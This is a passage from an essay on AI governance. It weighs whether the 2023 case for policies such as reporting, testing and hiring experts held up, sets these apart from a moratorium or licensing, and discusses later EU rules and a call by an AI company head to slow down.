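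### Was the reasoning good in 2023?

The reasoning was good for some policies and incomplete for others. By 2023 a person could reasonably have given AGI a 10% chance or more of arriving within the next decade or so. Reporting, testing and hiring experts took little effort or money and were easy to reverse, and governments would learn something from them whatever happened. The case for starting these measures was strong in 2023 and had been nearly as strong in 2020.

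The forecasts could not justify a moratorium or a strict licensing system in the same way. Someone might have had good reasons to support either, such as a well-founded belief that the next generation of models would be too dangerous to build. But anyone who argued only that AGI was coming sooner had not addressed whether the policy would help, which was the question Flynn and Muehlhauser found hardest.

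How things turned out is a separate question, and there is still little evidence on it. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he asked for outside evaluators and for permission under competition law for companies to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025. It is a good sign for the early rules that the head of a leading developer later wanted something similar. But this doesn't show that the rules have made anyone safer, and the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.

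Even a clear outcome would not settle whether people had reasoned well. Asking for reports in 2023 will have been sensible even if AGI does not arrive until 2060, just as it is sensible to insure a house that never burns down. If AGI arrives in 2030 and goes badly, that will not show that a moratorium would have worked.
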